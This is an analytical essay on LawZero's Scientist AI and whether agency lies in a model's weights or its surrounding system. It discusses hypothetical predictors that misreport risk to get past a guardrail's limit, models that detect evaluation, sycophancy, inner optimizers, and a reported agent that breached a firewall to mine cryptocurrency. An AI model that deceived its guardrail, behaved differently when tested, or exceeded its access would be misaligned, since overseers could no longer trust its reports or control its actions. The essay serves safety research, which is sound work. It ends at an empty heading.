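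Snover is right that the hot dog app is safe, but it is safe because little depends on its answer, not because it has few possible outputs. A guardrail also has only two outputs, allow and block, yet a single wrong "allow" could be disastrous if the guardrail controls a powerful agent's access to the electricity grid. LawZero wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, so restricting its outputs would not remove the danger from a hidden goal.

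Operators could also check the predictor's record. If the true risk of procedure 3 were 30%, the chance of using it ten times without serious harm would be about 3%, so operators would soon notice a consistent distortion. This check works for harms that are frequent, visible and survivable. It would not catch a model that was accurate in ordinary cases and misreported the risk only when the stakes were unusually high.

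Missing context helps the operators somewhat, because a stateless model that receives exactly the same query in a test and in real use has no basis for misreporting only in real use. But in practice the queries will rarely be identical, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

An incident at Alibaba gives some support to each side. According to LawZero, Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection through the firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero attributes this to implicit agency. But the agent could do it only because its deployment gave it access to the network and the hardware, and the company's cybersecurity department was the first to notice. A defence outside the model therefore worked, even though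 LawZero traces the cause to training. However, cryptocurrency mining leaves obvious traces, and a distorted probability might not leave any.

Some people who attribute agency to the system still look for it inside the model. Snover's first step in building a safe system is to understand the flaws of its components. A hidden goal in the model would be one such flaw. He calls this step the hardest with AI, because models do not come with published failure rates like those for hard disks.

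In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) call agency a "system property". They divide it into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without human oversight) and goal persistence (continuing despite obstacles). But they propose to measure all three inside the model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an output). An "agency slider" would then shift the activations in a chosen direction until the probe's reading reached a set level. They prefer this to monitoring outputs because an agent might strategically manipulate its outputs.

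Boddy and Joseph present this as a proposal that still needs empirical validation. If it worked, it might help find hidden goals, but it would miss the agency in System B. The predictor computes the same activations for the same six statements whether a scaffold prints the answers or acts on them, so a probe would give the same reading in Systems A and B.

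## The case that agency comes from training and lies in the weights

If agency is a property of the predictor, a probe that gives the same reading in Systems A and B has missed no difference in agency between them. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion took roughly this view. In a thread under the announcement by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter argued that whether a model is an agent surely depends on how people train it, not on how they use it. Another replied that scaffolding also has an effect. The first commenter agreed to replace "train" with "create", which includes scaffolding, but maintained that agency depends on what the system tries to do, regardless of what people do in response to its outputs.

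With that change, the claim is no longer only about the weights. Another reply gives a more precise test, which helps separate a model's own goals from its users' goals.

### Outputs selected for their effects

According to this reply, a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. If people plan to respond differently, the agent has to change its output to get the same outcome. An oracle that works as intended instead gives the answer that meets a criterion such as truth, so if people respond differently, the outcome changes but the answer does not.

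Let *ρ* be the rule by which people or software turn an output into an action. An agent picks the output *a* with the highest expected utility E[*U* | *a*, *ρ*], so its choice depends on *ρ*. A truthful predictor outputs the probability of a statement given the evidence, and that calculation does not use *ρ*.

In the electricity grid example, an honest predictor reports a 30% chance of serious harm from procedure 3 in all three systems. A strategic predictor that prefers the power to return by evening would gain nothing from a false estimate of harm in System B, which ignores the estimate. But if it expects System C's 1% limit, it would report 0.5%, and System C would carry out procedure 3.

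The two versions of System C have the same scaffold and differ only in their weights. If the company lowers the limit to 0.2%, the version with the honest predictor becomes safer, because it switches to procedure 1. The strategic predictor reports 0.1% instead, so System C still carries out procedure 3.

However, a stateless predictor can adjust its report only if something indicates which system it is in. The query might contain a clue, such as an instruction that mentions the risk limit. Or the company might have trained the predictor inside System C, so that it reports 0.5% wherever anyone later installs it. A tester who changed only the scaffold around the finished weights would then see no change in the report and might conclude that the predictor was honest. To find the problem, the tester would have to compare the report with the evidence or retrain the model with a different scaffold.

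The test refutes the earlier claim that acting on an oracle's advice in any way makes it an agent, but it doesn't show that scaffolds are harmless. The same commenter accepted that an oracle in a feedback loop with its environment could become dangerous as easily as a model trained by reinforcement learning over long periods, but found an oracle that only writes plans much less worrying.

### A spectrum of training signals

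Another comment under the announcement by Bengio and colleagues explains how training might produce this kind of selection. The commenter, who noted that the paper represented Bengio's views, gave a separate version of the argument. In this version, training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when the signal depends more on outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, when the feedback loop with the world is tighter, and when more of the world lies between the model and the outcome.

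The resulting spectrum starts at the top with a system that is trained on something like a company's share price and that observes and acts many times a second for years. The commenter thought such a system, if competent, would almost certainly be a powerful agent. The reinforcement learning that developers were then using on language models is many steps lower. It also rewards outcomes, but the tasks are shorter and less tightly connected to the outside world. Objectives that score the output itself, regardless of its effects, are at the bottom.

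The logarithmic score from the tumour example is at the bottom of the spectrum. Training maximises the average of log *q*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is a query, *y* is the recorded answer and *q* is the model's probability for it. The formula does not depend on what anyone does with *q*. Higher on the spectrum, training maximises the average of *r*(*w*(*a*)), where *a* is the model's output, *w* is how the world responds to it and *r* is the reward for the result. Changing *w* can change which output training favours.

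If the grid company trains its predictor with the logarithmic score on records of similar restarts, 30% of which caused serious harm, the best report is 30%. Suppose instead that the company trains it inside System C, with a reward of 1 whenever the power returns by evening. An honest report for procedure 3 then leads System C to use procedure 2, which earns 0.55 on average. A false report of 0.5% earns 0.9. Training therefore pushes the predictor towards the false report, although nobody at the company wants to be deceived and the predictor may have started with no preference.

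The company could subtract a penalty *h* for serious harm. The false report then earns 0.9 − 0.3*h* and the honest one earns 0.55 − 0.005*h*, so the honest report earns more once *h* is above about 1.2. But if *h* is above about 88, the predictor earns more by exaggerating the risk of procedure 2, so that System C chooses procedure 1. A penalty between these values produces honest reports in this example. But training would still select the reports for their effects, and their honesty would depend on how well the company had set the penalty.

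The commenter acknowledged that developers could train a model at the bottom of the spectrum to copy the outputs of a system from the top, or add a scaffold later. The commenter also accepted that an agent might emerge by accident, since nobody understands training well enough to rule this out, but could not see how anyone could think a highly agentic result was about equally likely at every point on the spectrum. Raymond D, the critic who had raised the chess classifier example, agreed that the spectrum exists and that Bengio's proposals push away from agency, but he expected basically all of the proposals to break down with superhuman capabilities.

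### Imitation and approval

The exception for copying the outputs of agents matters more than the commenter suggested, because human text is written by agents. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues attribute implicit agency to two parts of ordinary training: imitation of human text and reward for human approval.

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The score depends only on the model's output and the recorded text, which puts this method at the bottom of the spectrum. But people often write to achieve something, such as persuading a reader or avoiding blame. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that a model may infer what goal a certain type of person would have and generate words that serve it, even if the prompt never mentions it. Operators cannot foresee every prompt, so they cannot be sure what kind of person the model will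 imitate.

Suppose a prompt describes an engineer who badly wants the power back and knows that software will block any procedure with a reported risk above 1%. A model that imitates people well has to fill in the risk the engineer reports for procedure 3. It might write 0.5%, because some engineers would. If the limit were 0.2%, it might write 0.1%. The output changes with how the software is expected to respond, although nobody has rewarded the model for the effects of its words. It learned this pattern from text by people who chose their words for their effects.

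This makes it harder to interpret the 2025 paper's statement that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals. The model may have no preference of its own about the electricity supply, but its answer would mislead the reader just as if it had one. LawZero's remedy is to treat whether procedure 3 would cause harm and what an engineer would say as separate questions.

Imitation would not necessarily limit a model to human abilities either. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model learns from almost all available writing, which no person could absorb. It can also use software tools for fast searches, and its copies can exchange information much faster than people can. Ordinary human motives might therefore be more dangerous in an AI than in a person.

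The other source of implicit agency is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for one of their effects, the approval of evaluators. If evaluators approve of an accurate but unwelcome answer 60% of the time and a flattering false one 80% of the time, training favours the false one. Bengio and colleagues give sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, as a present-day example of misalignment. Sycophancy can harm vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans.

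The 2025 paper compares this pressure to the one felt by people with controversial opinions, who often keep quiet about them to avoid judgement. A model penalised for objectionable answers might learn to misrepresent itself for similar reasons. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that implicit agency is the root cause of misalignment, but they write only that imitating human text "plausibly" leads a model to imitate human drives.

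### Formal versions of the test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already given a formal definition similar to the LessWrong test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

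The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, or changes the ice so that *p* is 0.25, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that is aware of the change and switches sides is an agent by this definition.

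Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph with two layers. One contains the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X* and its reward *U*. The other contains the mechanism behind each of these, which for *D* is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule responds. A variable counts as a goal only if the rule still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism when the variable has no further effects, and stops responding when the mouse's choice has no effects. The reward meets both conditions, but position fails the first because the mouse no longer adapts to the ice once its position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese.

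For the predictor, the relevant experiment is to change how the guardrail uses its reports. This would change the strategic predictor's rule for producing reports, but not the honest predictor's. However, two of Kenton and colleagues' examples weaken the definition's support for the view that agency lies in the weights.

An installed thermostat, for example, would not adapt if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, but its designers would have made a different one if they had known about the change. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its design process. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. This is stronger support for the claim that agency comes from training than for the claim that it lies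 in the weights.

A capable language model may be different. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions have new consequences. A user can give a language model the same kind of information in a prompt. If the model changes its risk report when the prompt mentions a new limit, it has adapted without any change to its weights, so the definition could apply to the finished model.

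The other example is a predictor, the "critic" in some reinforcement learning systems. It predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's objective is −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward and *Y* is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. Since the critic's predictions adapt to changes in the environment, the procedure labels it an agent whose goal is accuracy. An honest predictor, considered together with its training, would presumably get the same label. If new equipment cut procedure 3's risk to 5%, a retrained predictor would report 5%. It is honest because it adapts to changes in the risk but not to changes in what people do with the number.

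Kenton and colleagues also warn against modelling the critic as the only agent, because this would hide the fact that it and the actor together try to influence the environment. System B has a similar structure, with a predictor and a line of code that acts on its output. On this point their analysis supports the view that agency belongs to the whole system.

The 2022 definition gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead. (Matt MacDermott is also an author of the 2022 paper and of the 2025 Scientist AI paper.) They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a single decision, they predict the system's behaviour with the formula

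*m*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*βu*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *d* is an option, *s* is the situation, *u* is the expected utility under the supposed goal, and the sum is over all options *d*′. The number *β* represents skill. At zero the formula predicts random choice, and at a very high value it predicts the best option almost every time. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing at the best-fitting *β*:

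MEG = max over *β* of E[log *m*(*d* | *s*)] − log(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of options and the average is over what the system actually does. For a mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies reach an easier goal by chance, so success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it.

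The measure also shows why a tester should vary the response. Suppose the predictor can report only 30% or 0.5% for procedure 3, and the supposed goal is to restore power. In System C, the honest predictor always gives the less helpful report. MEG counts both consistent failure and consistent success as evidence of a goal, so the honest and strategic predictors both score 0.69. Now suppose the tester adds an equal number of cases in which the high report is more helpful by the same amount, and each query reveals which kind of case it is. The honest predictor still reports 30% every time, which no value of *β* predicts better than chance, so its score falls to zero. The strategic predictor switches to whichever report helps and still scores 0.69.

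MEG has its own problems as a measure of weights. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any goal that the system's outputs cannot affect. The strategic predictor would therefore score zero for restoring power if nobody used its reports, although its weights would be the same. A tester might also not think to test for the goal a model actually has. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence for goals, and caution that a system may have goals even when there is no evidence of them. They suggest that reverse-engineering what a network has learned could eventually work better, but consider behavioural methods more practical for now. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) continues research on the subject.

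### Knowledge of agents and the limits of accuracy

Raymond D doubts that training on accuracy alone would keep a model at the safe end of the spectrum. He argues that a system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. His example is the decision transformer, a model trained on records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that followed. When a user specifies a high reward, the model outputs actions that tend to lead to one. He also suggests that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy to itself and become deceptive.

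Bengio and colleagues answer that an honest predictor can model planning and deception in others without selecting its own outputs to achieve anything. That distinction seems right, and the decision transformer doesn't refute it, because the user supplies the goal by asking for a high reward. The suggestion about deception is more troubling because, if correct, training could put goals into the weights even though the objective never rewarded any. But it is an empirical conjecture, and Raymond D gave no evidence for it in the discussion.

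A different objection is that the correct answer can depend on how people respond. The statement that procedure 3 would cause serious harm avoids this problem because it is conditional. But if someone asks how likely serious harm is tonight, the correct answer is 30% in System B, which uses procedure 3, and 0.5% in System C, which uses procedure 2. A predictor that knew which system it was in would give different answers in the two systems, and a careless tester could mistake it for a strategic one.

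Self-fulfilling predictions, such as the bank example, are harder still, because a model could choose the forecast it preferred without ever being wrong. The LessWrong test explicitly excludes such cases, so the test alone gives no reason to think that a truthful model has no influence over events.

Raymond D sees a similar freedom in ordinary questions. Several theories of the world might fit the same data but give different answers, and a superintelligent AI might choose among them without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues propose removing this freedom by averaging over all plausible theories, weighted by how well they explain the data and how simple they are. Suppose two theories about the grid are equally plausible, and procedure 3 has no risk of serious harm under one and a 60% risk under the other. A model free to pick a theory could report zero, but under averaging the only correct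 answer is 30%. In practice a neural network will only approximate the average, so some freedom could remain in the errors.

Even the exact average is undefined when a question contradicts itself. The probability of *Y* given *X* is *P*(*X* and *Y*)/*P*(*X*). If *X* is impossible, this becomes 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to exclude inconsistent questions. They also propose asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. This would prevent self-fulfilling answers, but Raymond D thinks the method fails if AIs collude.

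The last objection came from another commenter, who accepted that training at the bottom of the spectrum probably produces much less agency for a fixed amount of computation. But agency is useful, so reaching a given ability, such as curing cancer, may take more computation without it. If more computation also makes accidental agency more likely, some or all of the advantage could disappear. Suppose the risk per unit of computation is ten times lower at the bottom of the spectrum, but the required ability takes twenty times as much computation. If risk grows in proportion to computation, training there is twice as risky overall.

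The commenter illustrated the point with the absurd method of picking weights at random until a network happens to perform well. This avoids the usual training process, but the commenter doubted that anyone would consider the result safer. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computation, because its answers should come closer to the single correct probability. The commenter thought that the net effect might depend on the ability in question and that it might take experiments to find out.

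## LawZero's 2026 safety case for a predictor without goals

Even if a perfectly accurate Predictor could not have hidden goals, real training never reaches perfect accuracy. A safety argument for the Scientist AI therefore has to cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces. Bengio and colleagues attempt this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced on 2 July 2026 and updated later that month. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The proof is only a few lines long, so the strength of the case depends almost entirely on the premises.

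### Separating claims from facts

Before training, software converts the source material into two kinds of records, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, where and when. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the software records only that the society wrote this. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a flood of web pages calling the Earth flat would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim. A model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

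The safety case treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, these statements must include "X is true". The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability.

Suppose that half of all restart procedures for an electricity grid are safe, and that engineers under pressure describe 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones as safe. A model that imitates engineers will write "safe" 75% of the time. But when an engineer has written "safe", the probability that the procedure is safe is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The Predictor has to distinguish the probability that an engineer will write "safe" from the probability that the procedure is safe, and estimate both correctly.

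The 60% is a Bayesian posterior, a starting belief updated on evidence. In general, the Predictor should approximate

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records and *P*₀ is the prior, which favours theories with short descriptions. The training objective *J* measures how far the Predictor is from *P*ₙ and is zero only when the two agree on every query. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and never on what the answers will bring about. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If the dataset has no record of a certain type of substation exploding, *P*ₙ might give a risk of 1% when the true figure is 30%. More computation brings the Predictor closer to *P*ₙ, but it takes more data to bring *P*ₙ closer to the truth.

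In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio described the approach as a change to the training objective and the data. The change to the data is large, and nobody has yet published a complete method for it. Many records are hard to classify. For example, a table of temperatures in a journal article could count as a measurement or as a claim by its authors. Treating it as a claim is more cautious but gives the Predictor fewer facts to learn from.

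Outside mathematics and science, nearly every record will be a communication act, so the Predictor will have little direct practice with factual statements about, say, a politician's motives. It might learn to read "X is true" as "a careful source would write X", and would then be imitating sources again. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many reports by different people in different languages and is therefore a simpler explanation. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, so the Predictor would have to learn language from the converted data.

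### What consequence-invariance forbids

Consequence-invariance applies to the objective, the way the algorithm updates the weights, and the choice among checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what somebody predicts or wants them to cause.

This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards later states of the world, updating the weights on the results of the model's own deployed answers, and choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts turned out best after release.

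The ban on choosing checkpoints this way is useful even though accuracy is the aim, because a checkpoint can score better by influencing the outcomes it predicts. Suppose one checkpoint publishes a 60% chance that certain banks will fail, and 60% of them do. Another publishes 95%, depositors panic, and 95% of the banks fail. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average logarithmic scores are −0.67 and −0.20, so a company that picked the better score would pick the checkpoint that causes bank runs.

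Developers are not even allowed to train the Predictor to avoid harm. If its answers contribute to an accident, they cannot penalise it for the accident, but they can add a record of what happened to a larger dataset and train a later model on that dataset. The Predictor is also allowed to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for inaccurate forecasts of events such as explosions, but not for the events themselves.

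Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. The definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if applying any such relabelling to the starting model relabels the results of training in the same way. A process that favoured Predictors for bringing about heads would fail this condition.

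One example in the safety case is a counter that moves one step left or right. The published prediction can set the chance of a step right anywhere between 25% and 75%. Let *b*(*z*) be the predicted chance of a step right from position *z*, minus one half. The mirror symmetry between left and right requires *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), so *b*(0) = 0. A Predictor with the goal of moving the counter to +5 would have to push it right from 0, so the symmetry excludes that goal. But a Predictor that pushed the counter back to 0 from both sides would satisfy the symmetry condition.

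The mathematical version therefore excludes some goals and permits others. Its strength depends on how many symmetries of this sort the real world has. A blackout and a working grid, for example, are not symmetric in the way heads and tails are. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how common such symmetries are. They add that the property is difficult to certify from a model's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for future work. The plain-language rule is probably more useful in practice, since an inspector can check it by reading the training code.

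### The guardrail's calculation

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm *H* if the answer is released and if the system outputs nothing. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set amount *α* or more.

LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the estimate would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.8. A guardrail with *α* = 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about 10%, would withhold the estimate.

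The guardrail's preference about outcomes is written in readable code, like the risk limit in System C. Both rely on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so they are equally vulnerable if those estimates are too low.

Small risks can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, *A*safe, for the deployment as a whole. They have to assume that even a perfect Predictor would stay within it, because they have no rule yet for dividing the total among individual answers. They also assume that silence is the cautious choice, which might not be true during a blackout or a medical emergency.

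### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*safe, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem (number 5.26 in the paper) is

Pr(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*bad × *R*shell.

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. If developers drew weights at random, as they do before training starts, and kept only the draws that fell into one band, some fraction of these would be dangerous. *R*shell is the largest such fraction in any band. *C*bad is an upper limit on how many times more common training can make dangerous Predictors within a band.

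In every band, the dangerous fraction among random draws is at most *R*shell, and the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*bad times that fraction. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed *C*bad × *R*shell. This bound holds at every step of training, which is its advantage over an argument about perfect accuracy.

If one random draw in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors up to 1,000 times more common (*C*bad = 1,000), the probability that training produces one is at most one in a million. If *C*bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. The theorem requires only that *C*bad be finite, so it can hold and still provide no assurance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *C*bad nor the probability of a dangerous random draw can be computed directly in practice.

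A LessWrong commenter imagined picking weights at random until a network performs well. *R*shell is the rate at which this method would produce dangerous Predictors. LawZero's safety case depends on that rate being extremely low.

### Are the two factors small?

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*shell is small because serious harm requires coordination. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Each user is harmed gradually by 100 replies that the Predictor wrongly approves, so it must make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

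LawZero calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence the number could be very different, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose that bad generalisation, without any goal, gives one Predictor in a million a general blind spot for slow psychological harm. That Predictor might make most of the 10,000 errors at once, and *R*shell would then be at least about 10⁻⁶. Although this is small, a *C*bad of a million would be enough to make the bound vacuous.

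An appendix to the paper addresses the problem with a more detailed bound. In simplified notation, the dangerous fraction within a band is at most

exp(*K* + *M* + log *N* − *d*Ψ).

Here *K* measures how far training concentrates on dangerous Predictors by accident, *M* allows for peculiarities of the random starting weights, and *N* is the number of error patterns that would lead to the harm. The number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ is *d*, and Ψ measures how strongly this variety works against a harmful pattern. If *d* is a million and the other terms add up to 100, the bound is *e*⁻⁹⁰⁰ when Ψ is 0.001 and 1 when Ψ is 0.0001.

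Bengio and colleagues warn that the protection can collapse if many Predictors in the band make the same kind of harmful error. A shared blind spot could produce such errors. To counter this, they propose giving questions about harm substantial weight in training, so that a blind spot raises the loss. This should help with harms that the designers thought to ask about.

The argument about *C*bad relies on consequence-invariance. Training can make very rare properties common. For example, trained weights often give calibrated forecasts, which random weights almost never do. But the loss rewards calibration directly, and comparing Predictors within a band of equal loss is meant to remove this effect. Since nothing in training rewards harm, dangerous Predictors could become more common within a band only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training favours.

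The ban on selecting for consequences matters because repeated selection can make a rare property far more common. If a company trains eight Predictors independently and keeps the one with the best real-world results, a rare property can become at most eight times as common. Twenty such rounds, each starting from variants of the last winner, could in principle multiply its frequency by 8²⁰, or more than 10¹⁸. Reinforcement learning involves far more than twenty rounds. Managers who occasionally drop a disappointing design are also selecting for consequences, but this is much less worrying.

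Accidental correlations are harder to dismiss. Misleading a guardrail consistently across 10,000 conversations takes ability, which training favours. Among networks with the same loss, training may also favour those that reason with general methods over those that rely on many special rules. People have long asked whether predictors that reason in general ways also tend to have goals.

### Inner optimizers and unspoken knowledge

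An inner optimizer is a goal-pursuing process that training creates inside a model because it helps with the task. In the LessWrong discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant argued that the model that best predicts the data will probably contain one, because consequentialists, which choose actions by their expected results, are more general than a collection of heuristics. Another participant objected that the examples started with an agent trapped in a box, whereas developers make real predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. That is a fair description of training, but it does not determine what kind of process will fit the observations best.

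Bengio and colleagues try to make the question unnecessary. If the Predictor's answers match *P*ₙ exactly, it is as safe as *P*ₙ, even if something like planning goes on inside it. An inner optimizer can do harm only by departing from *P*ₙ, and serious harm requires coordinated departures, which are among the rare patterns that *R*shell already counts.

This is a good answer for harms that take thousands of errors. It is much weaker when one error is enough, and the safety argument explicitly concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. For example, the guardrail might have to decide once whether to give another AI permanent control of the electricity grid. With the same 1% chance of any given error, *R*shell would be 1%, and a *C*bad of 100 would make the bound vacuous. A wrong answer to this one question might also barely raise an inner optimizer's training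 loss. If the question makes up a billionth of the training queries and the error adds 5 units of loss, the average loss rises by 0.000000005.

Even if a stateless model receives identical queries in training and in real use, it might still misreport only in real use. A study from LawZero's research list found that language models can recognise dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and that developers generally use only during training. The study discusses the possibility that a model could use dropout to detect that it is in training, whatever the query contains. Developers could avoid this particular clue by training the Predictor without dropout.

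A related difficulty is that a model may represent something internally that its answers do not express. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, describes the Scientist AI as an attempt to let people query what the model actually believes, in ordinary language. The Explainer must state its reasons, the Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities determine the final answer. A plausible argument that does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

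However, some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A network might detect a pattern in transformer readings that precedes explosions, although no sentence describes the pattern. This is dangerous only if the network's answers about explosions fail to reflect the pattern, since nobody could then find the omission in the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have solved this problem only in part. They rely again on the claim that a harmful pattern of omissions would be rare, so much of the case depends on *R*shell and *C*bad.

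The LessWrong post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a 2025 result by Bengio and others that limits the harm an agent could do. The result assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory of the world is among those the prior considers. The post treats this assumption as an open research problem rather than an embarrassment. The 2026 paper also assumes realizability, on the grounds that language, mathematics and code can together express any known scientific theory. Theorem 5.26 does not need the assumption, but only because it defines "dangerous" by the risk according to *P*ₙ. If *P*ₙ wrongly assigns a low risk to a deployment, the theorem doesn't count that deployment as dangerous, even if it causes harm.

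### Where the case concerns weights and where it concerns systems

The argument for accuracy concerns the weights. If the Predictor's answers are close to *P*ₙ, every copy's answers are too, whoever installs it. Bengio and colleagues support the argument with results that hold in the limit of unlimited computation and with their assumptions about language.

Theorem 5.26 concerns a deployed system. Whether a Predictor is dangerous depends on the harm *H*, the limits *α* and *A*safe, the guardrail, and the setting in which people use the answers. The same weights might be dangerous behind a loose guardrail but not a strict one. If nothing the system outputs can affect *H*, no Predictor is dangerous, even one with many hidden goals. The theorem no longer applies if somebody removes the guardrail.

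The theorem does not measure agency. A Predictor that preferred to have the power back by evening, and skewed its estimates accordingly, would not count as dangerous unless this made *H* sufficiently more likely, while one with no preferences would count as dangerous if its errors happened to have that effect. The theorem bounds the risk of harm from one type of deployment. The absence of goals in the weights is an explanation of why that risk should be low, but the theorem does not prove that they are absent.

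A critic of the earlier proposal argued in *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that seeking information as an agent tends to be the best way to do science. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues address a similar objection, that competitive AI must run experiments, use tools and look for information. They put any agency this requires in the scaffold, which may search databases and run code. The results may enter the Predictor only as context for the current question, and new documents must be contextualized first. If a trained component chooses which tool to use, its success must be measured by a lower *J*, not by an effect in the world.

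Explicit criteria in a scaffold are an improvement over goals hidden in weights, but a scaffold that includes a trained tool-chooser is no longer entirely readable code. Bengio and colleagues also allow for a scaffold that calls an untrusted agent and uses the Predictor to check the agent.

Self-fulfilling predictions are one case in which the scaffold has to choose. Let *F*(*q*) be the chance of an event once the system has published the forecast *q*. In the earlier bank example, both 2% and 95% satisfy *q* = *F*(*q*). The Predictor estimates *F*(*q*), which has a definite value for each possible *q*, and the scaffold picks the forecast to publish. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues suggested picking without regard to consequences, for example by publishing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. The July paper lets the scaffold choose the forecast with less predicted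 harm, which gives it an explicit goal.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If a predicted traffic jam keeps drivers at home, the chance of a jam might be 10% after any forecast of at least 50% and 90% after any lower one. The scaffold would then publish a forecast close to 50% and be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

If the Predictor estimates *F* correctly, this approach removes its freedom to choose among forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is presumably that the historical record shows only what followed the published forecast, not what would have followed a different one. Bengio and colleagues propose adding to the dataset small artificial cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome.

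### What the paper leaves out

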